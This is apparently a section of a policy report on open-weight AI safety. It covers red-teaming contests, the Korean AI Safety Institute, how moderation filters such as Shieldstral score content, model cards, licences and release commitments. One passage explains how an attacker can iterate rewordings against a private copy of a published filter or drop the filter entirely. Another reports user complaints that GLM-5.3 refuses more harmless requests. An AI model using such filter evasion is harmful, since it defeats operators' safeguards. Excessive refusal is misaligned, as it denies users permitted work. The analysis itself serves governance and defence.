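Public contests bring in people who think differently from a company's staff, and the 2024 event drew professionals from finance, health care and law. But participants choose what to attack, and false information accounted for 42% of the attacks. These attacks are useful to a company that runs a chatbot, but it can learn little from them about whether a model would help with biological weapons. Few members of the public could judge whether an answer about a pathogen was correct.

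The Singapore government held a similar contest later in 2024, in English and in each team's native language. Cohere's Aya Expanse-8B was one of the four models tested, according to the University of Tokyo (2024), which sent participants. Seoul National University's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) reports that a Korean team, including researchers from Naver, came third. In 2026 the phone company LG Uplus, an affiliate of LG, entered its own model in an industry contest in Barcelona with about 100 testers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus to Validate AI on the Global Stage*.

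Korea also has contractors that specialise in red-teaming. AIM Intelligence (2025) lists the Korean government as a client for red-teaming Naver's HyperCLOVA X and Upstage's Solar, but the list comes from the firm's own sales slides and includes no results. 정 (2026) reports in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that another firm, Selectstar, tests AI services that companies already use by attacking them.

Amazon is much richer and can pay for more red-teaming. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that one of Amazon's contractors, ActiveFence, has more than 150 specialists and wrote over 9,700 attacks in 20 categories, more than 40 times the size of SK Telecom's test set. The comparison is rough because SK Telecom also used other red-team prompts in training, and most of its test attacks are long conversations.

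### The Korean AI Safety Institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in November 2024, evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. For most of them it published only the model's name and the kinds of test, as 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao. In June 2026 the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refused, though some models will still appear without their names.

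The institute did not test any of the 42 models before release, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). In August 2026, South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models. Test results that arrive after an open-weight model's release can improve only the next version.

The institute also plans to red-team autonomous agents and test for misuse in Korean under a government agreement with Anthropic. In October 2026, it presented work on multimodal red-teaming, which covers images and other media as well as text, at a first joint workshop with its Japanese counterpart (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). A specialist from the security company SK Shieldus won a red-teaming contest in 2026 with attacks that combined inputs such as images, audio and video, according to Digital Today's *SK Shieldus' Kim Byeong-hyeon wins Judgement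 Day AI red team hacking competition*.

### How a filter works

A filter model reads a request or an answer, which may include images, and returns a label or a score. Older filters sort content into fixed categories of harm. Mistral (2024) released one with nine categories for its hosted service and also used it in its chatbot, Le Chat. Fixed categories work poorly for some services, since a discussion of hacking may be fine on a security research site but out of place on a mental-health platform.

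Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, lets the operator write the rules. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Each check has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content itself. The model assigns one number to "yes" and another to "no", and the filter converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

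s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the two numbers. If z_yes exceeds z_no by 2, the score is about 0.88. By default, the filter flags content that scores above 0.5, but operators can change the threshold. Mistral advises asking about one rule at a time, so a service that checks ten rules on both requests and answers needs 20 calls per exchange. Asking one broad question instead, such as whether the content is unsafe, uses less computing power but does not identify which rule the content broke.

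*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model of the same name on about 54.1 million examples, most of them from public safety datasets. For another 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. Shieldstral was given the same passage with a question about each rule and had to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. This taught it to apply the specific rule in the question instead of answering "yes" to anything unpleasant.

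The usual measure of a filter's accuracy is F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that really break the rule, with recall (R), the share of rule-breaking items that the filter flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The Shieldstral filter averaged 84.9% on text tests and 83.8% on tests that include images. On a separate test of unfamiliar rules, it scored 91.3%, while OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. The scores below, in percent, come from Mistral's model card for the filter, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

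| | Shieldstral (Mistral) | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion | 20 billion |
| Operator writes the rules | yes | no | yes |
| ToxicChat: requests, English | 84.1 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
| HarmBench: answers, English | 87.0 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| PolyGuard: requests, 17 languages | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| RTP-LX: requests, 28 languages | 70.3 | 67.3 | 83.9 |

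Shieldstral beat Qwen3Guard on 11 of the 15 text-safety comparisons on the card, but the difference was under two points on 12 of the 15. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", and Mistral averaged the results from counting it as safe and as unsafe, whereas an operator would choose the setting that suited the service. None of the filters in Mistral's comparison comes from a Korean developer. Korean is one of Shieldstral's 12 listed languages, but Mistral warns on the card that reliability varies between languages and falls with disguised text and very long documents.

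A filter with an F1 score of about 85% can still make many mistakes in everyday use. Suppose it has 85% precision and recall on a test in which half the items are harmful. It misses 15% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 15% of the safe ones. If only 100 of a service's 10,000 requests are harmful, the same filter catches 85 of them and flags 1,485 harmless requests. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through.

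### Publishing a filter beside the weights

A hospital that builds an assistant on an open-weight model wants to stop harmful answers but may have nobody who can train a filter. It can download Mistral's filter, Shieldstral, for free, write rules for its own patients and staff, and run everything on its own machines. Patient data need not go to Mistral, which does not offer Shieldstral through its API, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. Casper and colleagues consider releasing filters alongside open weights very valuable for users like this.

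The filter is a separate set of files, and the main model runs without it, so an attacker who wants the model to write ransomware can leave the filter out.

Publishing a filter can also help people attack the services that use it. An attacker can run a private copy, reword a request until its score drops below the threshold, and then send that wording to the service. Operators can make this harder by keeping their rules and thresholds secret or by training the filter further on their own examples. They can also watch for repeated attempts.

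## Model cards and technical reports

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model depends on the developer's documents to learn what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the main document is the model card.

### Model card, technical report and system card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019. They wanted each model to come with a short document on its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, because an average score can hide poor performance for some groups. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, which adopted the idea.

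A model card on Hugging Face is a text file with a header that lists details such as the model's language, licence and training datasets. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* advises developers to describe the model's intended uses, its limitations and biases, and how they trained it. Cards are "not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

The section of a model card that matters most for safety covers bias, risks and limitations. In user studies by Hugging Face, writers found this section the longest and most challenging, although it was the second place that readers looked. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* assigns it to someone who understands a model's social effects, and a small company may not employ such a person.

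A technical report is longer and explains to other engineers how the developer built the model. Z.ai's *GLM-5*, for example, covers the model's attention mechanism and new software for reinforcement learning. A system card is the long safety report that frontier labs publish with a major model. Developers use these names loosely. OpenAI called its document on gpt-oss-120b a model card, but it covers refusals, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, as a system card would.

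### What 500 model cards contain

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. One of the paper's authors also works at Naver.

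The last figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, because their cards and licences do not mention Alibaba's usage policy. Including them would raise the share to about 40%, but someone who read only the card would still not know the policy existed.

To measure how much safety information the cards contain, the researchers searched them for keywords in 12 risk categories based on a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. Some keywords allowed any ending, so "biolog*" found both "biology" and "biological". Information security came up most often, in the cards for 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256) and harmful bias (183).

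More popular models did not have more thorough cards. The researchers found that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords per card (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety keywords, while Qwen's contained few. Developers therefore seem to gain little popularity from documenting safety well. But the sample included only already popular models, so it cannot show whether a good card helps an unknown model find users.

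Counting keywords is a crude way to measure documentation. The word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, even in a sentence about programming. The card for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out after the study's sample, illustrates the problem. It has no refusal test and no biology test, yet it contains keywords from five of the 12 categories:

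| Risk category | Matching word in the GLM-5.3 card | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | "cyber" | the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "capability" | the same skill |
| Data privacy | "unauthorized" | forbidden commands in a programming test |
| Environmental impacts | "environment" | the software in which a test runs |
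| Human-AI configuration | "interaction" | exchanges between the model and that software |

Only the first keyword match identifies the right risk. A keyword search also cannot distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested it or when its safeguards fail. The method can also undercount safety information, because a list of English words misses Korean or Chinese text, and a short card that links to a long safety report gets a low count. Even so, the 75.2% figure probably overstates the share of cards with safety information that a user could act on.

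### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used human judgement instead of keywords to score 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover, for example, whether a company discloses its training data, evaluates risks before release and publishes the results, or explains how it enforces its usage policy. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4% of the indicators.

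The table shows four of the developers surveyed and two frontier labs. The last four columns give the number of indicators each company satisfied in each area.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Who prepared the report | Model information (of 4) | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards in the model (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | AI21 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
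| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | researchers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | researchers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | researchers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | researchers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed more than the frontier labs about how their models work, but much less about risks and safeguards. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four, including the mid-size developer AI21, evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time.

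The total scores are harder to compare, because seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers wrote the other six from public information. The companies' own reports averaged 54 points and the researchers' averaged 25. Companies can reveal facts that no outsider could have found. AI21 also gained 19 points, more than any other company, after companies responded to their first scores.

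Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on publicly visible facts, such as whether the weights are available. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap between AI21 and DeepSeek therefore probably reflects both a difference in openness and AI21's willingness to answer questions. That willingness also benefits users, since the answers are now public.

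Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cites the fall in Mistral's transparency score from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025 as a major drop. Part of the drop comes from changes in the assessment. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, the researchers made many indicators stricter, and the model they scored in 2025, Medium 3, does not have open weights. The 2025 score is therefore weak evidence about how Mistral documents its open-weight models.

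According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Cohere declined to take part, and Z.ai did not respond. One unnamed company said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

### The GLM-5.3 card, item by item

Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 opens with two short paragraphs on the model's gains in programming and cybersecurity. A table then compares the model with seven others on 16 benchmarks. The rest of the card contains instructions for running the model, notes on the test settings and a citation. The card lacks the sections Hugging Face recommends on intended uses, limitations and training data.

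OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss-120b are a useful comparison because they show what a frontier lab published about an open-weight model. They came out a year before Z.ai's, so Z.ai could have followed their example.

| Item | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (card, 2026) | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (card and accompanying paper, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | 13 benchmarks, mostly programming and office work | mathematics, science, programming, tool use, health, and an exam in 14 languages |
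| Refusal of harmful requests | none | tested |
| Jailbreaks | none | tested |
| Conflicting instructions | none | tested |
| Help with biological weapons | none | tested, partly with the non-profit SecureBio |
| Help with cyberattacks | three benchmarks, compared with other models | hacking challenges and five simulated networks, compared with a risk level |
| Hostile fine-tuning | none | tested in biology and cybersecurity |
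| Conclusion about severe risk | none | below the High level in both fields |

"None" means that the card contains no such item, not necessarily that Z.ai skipped the test.

Z.ai documented its ability tests carefully. According to the notes in *GLM-5.3*, the company replaced the anti-cheating checks on two benchmarks because the originals could reject valid solutions. The notes also describe how Z.ai adjusted the time limits on a hacking benchmark for each model's speed, and name the outside organisations that ran two other tests. Safety results documented this way would have been much more useful to a hospital or bank than another programming score.

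The card is also vague about where the model's hacking ability came from. Z.ai calls it "emergent", but *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both can be true, since deliberate training can work better than planned. But someone who read only the card could easily conclude that the ability was an accidental by-product of training for other tasks.

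Users opened threads titled "More refusals than 5.2" and "Safety Maxxed to oblivion" on the *GLM-5.3* discussion page. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with an Axios report that Z.ai planned to strengthen the model's safety controls while it withheld the weights. If Z.ai did make the model more cautious, the card does not show by how much, or whether the model now refuses more harmless requests.

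The GLM-5.3 model card cites the GLM-5 technical report for further detail. Z.ai published that report six months before GLM-5.3, so it cannot describe the later training behind the new model's gains.

Frontier labs' documents have gaps too. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it detected violations of its usage policy and warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the system card for o3, a later model.

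### An LG card and two Mistral models

LG AI Research includes safety scores in its model card for K-EXAONE 2.0, while Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 has none. The ROK-Fortress score is more informative than the one on LG's own KGC-Safety test, which is nearly perfect and therefore close to the limit of what that test can measure.

Mistral's documentation varies from model to model. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and downloadable weights, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists no information on its pretraining or fine-tuning data. Without that information, users cannot tell whether Mistral removed dangerous material from the training data or whether the data included benchmark answers. Mistral did describe the training examples and known weaknesses of its Shieldstral filter.

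### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose that developers publish a separate "safety card" with each open-weight model. Their template focuses on where the model's behaviour came from and what happened when the developer tested it, and makes benchmark scores optional.

The most unusual part of the template covers the model's "heritage". Developers often train a new model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to score the new model's answers. The new model can pick up the other model's behavior, including which requests it refuses, even if the developer never copied any weights. Users who don't know this happened cannot check whether the new model has inherited the other model's weaknesses.

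Developers use the template to name every upstream model and its provider, and to state whether each model wrote training examples, served as a model to imitate, gave feedback during training, or only judged test results. They also estimate what share of the training data came from upstream models and mark which behaviours those models may have shaped. SK Telecom's use of GPT-5 to grade red-team attacks on A.X K2 would count as judging only. In the GLM-5.3 card, Z.ai names an OpenAI model as the judge for one of its benchmarks, but does not say whether it trained on any other model's outputs.

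In the section on safety behaviour, developers record how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks. They give the number of test prompts and state whether people or a model graded the answers. They also report how little effort it took to bypass the safeguards, which is especially useful for open-weight models.

However, the template mostly covers how a model responds to requests, and has no dedicated section for what the model could do if someone removed its refusals. Z.ai could complete most of it for GLM-5.3 without mentioning the model's hacking scores. A section on dangerous-capability evaluations would fill this gap.

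Anyone who modifies a model would have to repeat the safety tests and update the card. Hugging Face lists three fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3 and 37 versions that store its parameters at lower precision. The people who make such versions are often volunteers, and many would probably copy the original card unchanged.

Chae and colleagues also answer the objection that companies will report selectively. They argue that this is harder when a model's card, use policy and licence have to agree, and they suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. Consistency between documents would do little to expose undisclosed training on another model's outputs, because often only the developer knows about it. A company that had broken a rival's terms of service this way would have a strong reason to leave the heritage section blank.

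Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the heritage section. Developers may need new tests for the section on safety behaviour, but they should already know which models they used in training. Even a company with a very small safety team could publish a list of them.

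## Licences and acceptable use policies

A developer that publishes a model's weights normally attaches a licence, the legal text that permits others to copy, change and use the files. Some developers also add an acceptable use policy. Neither document has any technical effect, so the model runs the same whether or not a user follows the terms.

### What a licence can do for safety

Licences mainly influence people who have something to lose in court. Someone who uses a model to write ransomware is already committing a serious crime, and breaking a licence adds little to their legal risk. At a hospital or cloud company, lawyers read the terms before anyone installs the model, and the organisation usually follows the terms or picks a different model.

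Use restrictions matter most when a use is legal but the developer objects to it. MiniMax's policy for its M2.5 model, as copied in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licence texts, forbids users to support "any military purpose". A defence contractor can lawfully use AI models, so this rule could change what it does. The policy's bans on breaking the law and exploiting minors add much less, because those acts are already illegal.

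A licence can also give a site such as Hugging Face grounds to remove a modified model that breaches it, or a hosting company grounds to refuse a customer. But new terms do not apply to models that a developer has already released under a permissive licence. Z.ai tightened its licence for GLM-5.3 after releasing GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model, under the MIT licence.

### The main types of licence

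Permissive licences are the most common. Chae and colleagues found them on 307 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also covers patents. Neither licence restricts what people can use the work for.

DeepSeek wrote its own licence for V3 but chose MIT for R1. Many Chinese developers then adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025, according to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

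A modified permissive licence keeps most of the MIT text and adds a condition, usually about money. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes several. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required commercial products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Mistral's stricter licence for Devstral 2, a programming model, gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or to their employees. A large hospital group would at most have to display the model's name to use Kimi K2, but it would need a separate deal to use Devstral 2.

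Other licences forbid commercial use. Cohere combines a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, with an acceptable use addendum. LG AI Research and Mistral have released some models for non-commercial or research use only. These terms exclude law-abiding companies, including hosting services that would make the models easy to access, but an attacker can ignore the terms and run a model on a rented server.

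Custom licences can list forbidden uses. One of MiniMax's licences incorporates the company's prohibited uses policy and also forbids using the model or its outputs to improve any other language model. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its own licence. DeepSeek's distilled models, which it made by training other developers' models on R1's outputs, come under both the MIT licence and the licence of the original base model.

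Many developers use several types of licence, so knowing who developed a model is often not enough to know its terms. MiniMax released M1 under Apache 2.0 and Text-01 under a custom licence, while the licence for M2.7 restricts commercial use without prior authorisation, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

In 2026 Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers made their licences more restrictive. Brand and Lambert connect both changes to how competitive open models have become. A developer whose model rivals the best closed ones loses more income when another company hosts it without paying.

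The table shows the terms of recent models. The Kimi K3 entry follows Moonshot AI's licence text, and Willison quotes the Devstral 2 condition. The Mistral Large 3 entry is based on a brief mention in Laurent (2026), *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*.

| Developer | Model | Licence | Condition on commercial use | Forbidden uses in the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | custom, close to MIT | security review for hosting businesses with group revenue above $10 billion in 12 months | none |
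| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | none | none |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | custom | separate agreement for hosting businesses with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months | missing |
| MiniMax | M3 | MiniMax Community License | attribution and notification; separate agreement above a revenue threshold | yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | none | none |
| Mistral | Devstral 2 | modified MIT | no rights for companies with monthly revenue above $20 million | missing |
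| DeepSeek | R1 (2025) | MIT | none | none |
| DeepSeek | V4 | missing | missing | missing |
| Cohere | models under its non-commercial licence | CC BY-NC 4.0 with addendum | commercial use forbidden | yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T | custom | missing | missing |
| LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom, Naver, AI21, TII | current flagships | missing | missing | missing |

"Missing" means the same as in the earlier tables. Most of the conditions in the table depend on a company's revenue, not on what it does with the model.

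### The GLM-5.3 licence, clause by clause

Z.ai released its flagship models up to GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. GLM-5.3, whose weights it published in late August 2026, has its own licence, written in English and Chinese. The Italian IT company noze describes the licence in its article *GLM-5.3*.

Z.ai's licence begins with a grant that follows the MIT License almost word for word. Anyone may use, copy, change, distribute and sell the "Software", which includes the weights, configuration files and code for running and training the model. Z.ai also explicitly permits fine-tuning.

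In the licence, "Model as a Service" means giving third parties access to the model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that gives them meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. An ordinary API fits this definition. The definition excludes products that use the model only inside specific features, and services that just pass requests on to a model hosted elsewhere.

The one added condition applies only if the licensee or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. All revenue counts, not just income from AI. Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before it uses the model "for any commercial purpose". Read literally, this includes internal use as well as hosting, so a large cloud company would need the review even if it only wanted GLM-5.3 to help its own programmers.

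Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, and must do so "reasonably". The clause contains no criteria, deadline or right of appeal. Brand and Lambert also point out that the licence does not define "affiliates", although Chinese law defines the Chinese term. A company with many subsidiaries and part-owned ventures could therefore struggle to work out whether it exceeds the threshold.

Moonshot had published almost the same condition with Kimi K3 a month earlier. Its definition and two exclusions closely match Z.ai's, but Z.ai's threshold is 500 times higher, and Z.ai requires a security review where Moonshot requires a separate agreement. The table applies both conditions to hypothetical cases.

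| User | Needs Z.ai's review for GLM-5.3 | Needs an agreement with Moonshot for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group that runs the model on its own servers for its own staff | no | no |
| Start-up with $5 million in annual revenue that sells API access | no | no |
| Hosting company with $2 billion in annual revenue that sells API access | no | yes |
| Cloud company with $100 billion in annual revenue that sells API access | yes | yes |
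| The same cloud company, using the model only for its own programmers | probably | probably |
| Accounting software company with $15 billion in annual revenue that hosts no models but uses this one inside a single feature | no | no |

Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

### Safety, commerce or both

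Z.ai had a safety reason to add a condition to this model's licence, because the model's unexpected hacking ability had already led the company to delay releasing the weights. The largest cloud companies could offer the model to millions of customers, and a review could check whether they filter requests, keep records and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. If Z.ai had only wanted a share of hosting income, it could also have copied Moonshot's openly commercial agreement.

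The $10 billion revenue threshold for the review is badly placed for preventing misuse. An attacker can download the weights or use a smaller host. Cloudflare, for example, sells access to GLM-5.3 and does not need the review because its revenue is far below $10 billion. Even a small host with no filters is exempt, while the companies above the threshold are the ones most likely to have large security teams already.

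Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in the same month under a plain MIT licence, which also weakens the safety explanation. According to Laurent, Flash scored 63.4 on the programming test DeepSWE, against 66.9 for GLM-5.3 and 46.2 for GLM-5.2. Flash may be much worse at exploiting vulnerabilities, since programming and hacking are different skills. Still, by noze's count, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by 2 September, compared with 94,403 times for GLM-5.3.

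Z.ai also has a commercial interest in the review. Companies above the threshold are potentially its strongest competitors in hosting, which now brings in most of Z.ai's revenue. Z.ai sets the method of the review, so it could delay a competitor or use the review to start negotiations over payment. The clause does not mention a fee, and Z.ai may never use the review this way.

On balance, the condition does more to give Z.ai commercial leverage than to protect against misuse. A licence written mainly for safety would cover every company that offers the model to the public, whatever its size, and list the safeguards each must have. OpenAI and Anthropic control access more directly. Both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company can enforce that rule only while it keeps the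 weights on its own servers.

### Can a use policy sit beside an open-source licence?

Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen on its website and releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that the policy and the licence conflict, and that the licence usually takes precedence.

Apache 2.0 does not expressly prohibit use restrictions, but Chae and colleagues conclude that its terms are incompatible with them. Their argument starts with Section 2, which grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions for redistribution, such as including a copy of the licence, but none concerns the purpose of the use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also rejects licences that discriminate between fields of use, so a developer that adds a ban on military use to Apache 2.0 can no longer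 properly call the result open source.

Chae and colleagues also cite Section 9 of Apache 2.0 to show that users do not have to accept the licence, but that section covers warranties and support that redistributors choose to offer. Their point is still sound, because the licence does not require users to click or sign anything.

Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen would be hard to enforce against people who download the models, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Suppose a marketing company reads a Qwen model's card and licence, then uses the model for something that only the policy forbids. Alibaba would struggle to claim copyright infringement, because the licence allowed the use. It would also struggle to claim breach of contract, because the company never agreed to the policy and may never have seen it. The policy is easier to enforce on Alibaba's own hosted service,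 where customers open accounts and accept terms.

Alibaba might have some room to restrict use if it made each user accept the policy before downloading, because it could argue that those users had promised not to do certain things that the licence would otherwise allow. However, anybody who received a copy from one of those users would have the full Apache rights without having promised anything.

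To remove the conflict, Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 for AI models. It would attach the use policy, treat the model card as the required notice, and state whether people may train other models on the outputs. MiniMax already does something similar by making its prohibited uses policy part of the licence.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before adopting a custom licence. Lawyers know Apache 2.0 well, and a new text takes time to review. Brand and Lambert warn that custom licences create problems for users who have plenty of other models to choose from. Willison argued in 2025 that the restrictions on Meta's Llama could be enough to send users elsewhere. A developer that gives up an open-source licence can also lose part of the European exemption for open-source models.

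### Copyright, notice and consent

Open-source licences get much of their legal force from copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a user who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement. The developer did not need a signed contract, because copying the software without permission was already illegal.

Copyright may not protect model weights, because it requires a human author and a training program sets the weights automatically. No court has settled the question, but Chae and colleagues, citing work by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, consider weights less likely than source code to qualify. The same doubt applies to the text a model produces.

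If copyright does not cover model weights, people do not need a copyright licence to copy them. The conflict between Apache 2.0 and the Qwen policy would then matter less, but Alibaba would still need a contract to enforce the policy. Chae and colleagues' proposal to put the policy inside the licence would also be weaker. It would remove the contradiction, but users would still have to agree to the combined text before it could bind them as a contract.

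US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had linked to at the bottom of its web pages. A similar problem arises when someone downloads a model but never opens the licence file in its folder.

A large company would find it harder to claim that it didn't know the licence terms, because it probably has a record of its lawyers reviewing them and may have written to the developer about them. Z.ai therefore has a better chance of enforcing its review requirement against a $10 billion cloud company than MiniMax has of enforcing its list of forbidden uses against an anonymous individual. Modified models make it even harder to enforce terms against individuals, since somebody who downloads a fine-tuned copy from a stranger may never receive the original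 licence.

### Enforcing the terms

A developer has to find a breach before it can enforce its terms. Hosting is easier to detect than a forbidden use on a private server, because providers list the model publicly. Willison counted seven providers of Kimi K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter within about a day of the weights' release, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Moonshot can look up each company and check whether it has an agreement.

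A host can also pass restrictions on to its own customers. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models on its platform, forbids customers from removing attribution notices or using the models or their outputs to build competing products. It can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms. These rules protect Moonshot's business but would not stop a customer from using Kimi to write a phishing email.

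Z.ai has similar control over its own subscribers. The *Subscription Terms* for its coding plan limit each subscription to one person and forbid resale, and Z.ai can look for shared accounts in its traffic records. But to enforce a licence on downloaded weights, it might have to identify a user in another country, prove which model that user ran and pay for a lawsuit abroad. Chae and colleagues list differences between jurisdictions, unequal resources and the difficulty of detecting breaches as the main obstacles to enforcement.

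Developers also have less financial reason to enforce safety terms than commercial terms. If a cloud company hosts Kimi K3 without an agreement, Moonshot loses a fee that it can estimate and claim. Moonshot would struggle to show its own loss if a fraudster used the model to deceive pensioners, because the pensioners would lose the money. It might still sue to protect its reputation.

For these reasons, Chae and colleagues propose measures to supplement lawsuits. They suggest that sites such as Hugging Face remove models linked to repeated misuse, let users report violations, and give more prominence to developers with good safety practices. They also want users to acknowledge the safety information and accept the terms before downloading a model. Users could easily avoid this step by getting a copy from another site, but the developer would have a record of which accounts had agreed to the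 terms.

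## How developers decide whether to publish weights

After testing, documenting and licensing a model, a developer has to decide whether to release the weights immediately, delay their release, offer the model only as a hosted service, or publish a weaker version. Few mid-size developers have published rules for making this choice.

### The Seoul commitments

Several mid-size developers of open-weight models promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write rules for deciding whether to release a model. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments announced there, and four more joined later.

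Signatories promised to assess the risks of their models before release and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model if no safeguard could bring the risk back below it. Each company was to publish a safety framework, a written policy covering these points, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

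The commitments apply to "frontier" AI, defined as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A mid-size company could therefore sign and still argue that none of its models was covered. That argument was easier to make in 2024 than it is now, when some open-weight models come close to the best closed ones.

Six of the twelve mid-size developers surveyed signed, but the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of only two of them, Cohere and Naver, in 2025. Naver published its framework within weeks of the summit. It planned to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold.

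### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

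Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework in SaferAI's study | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | yes | yes | 8% |
| Naver | yes | yes | missing |
| Mistral, TII, Z.ai | yes | no | none |
| MiniMax | yes, after the summit | no | none |
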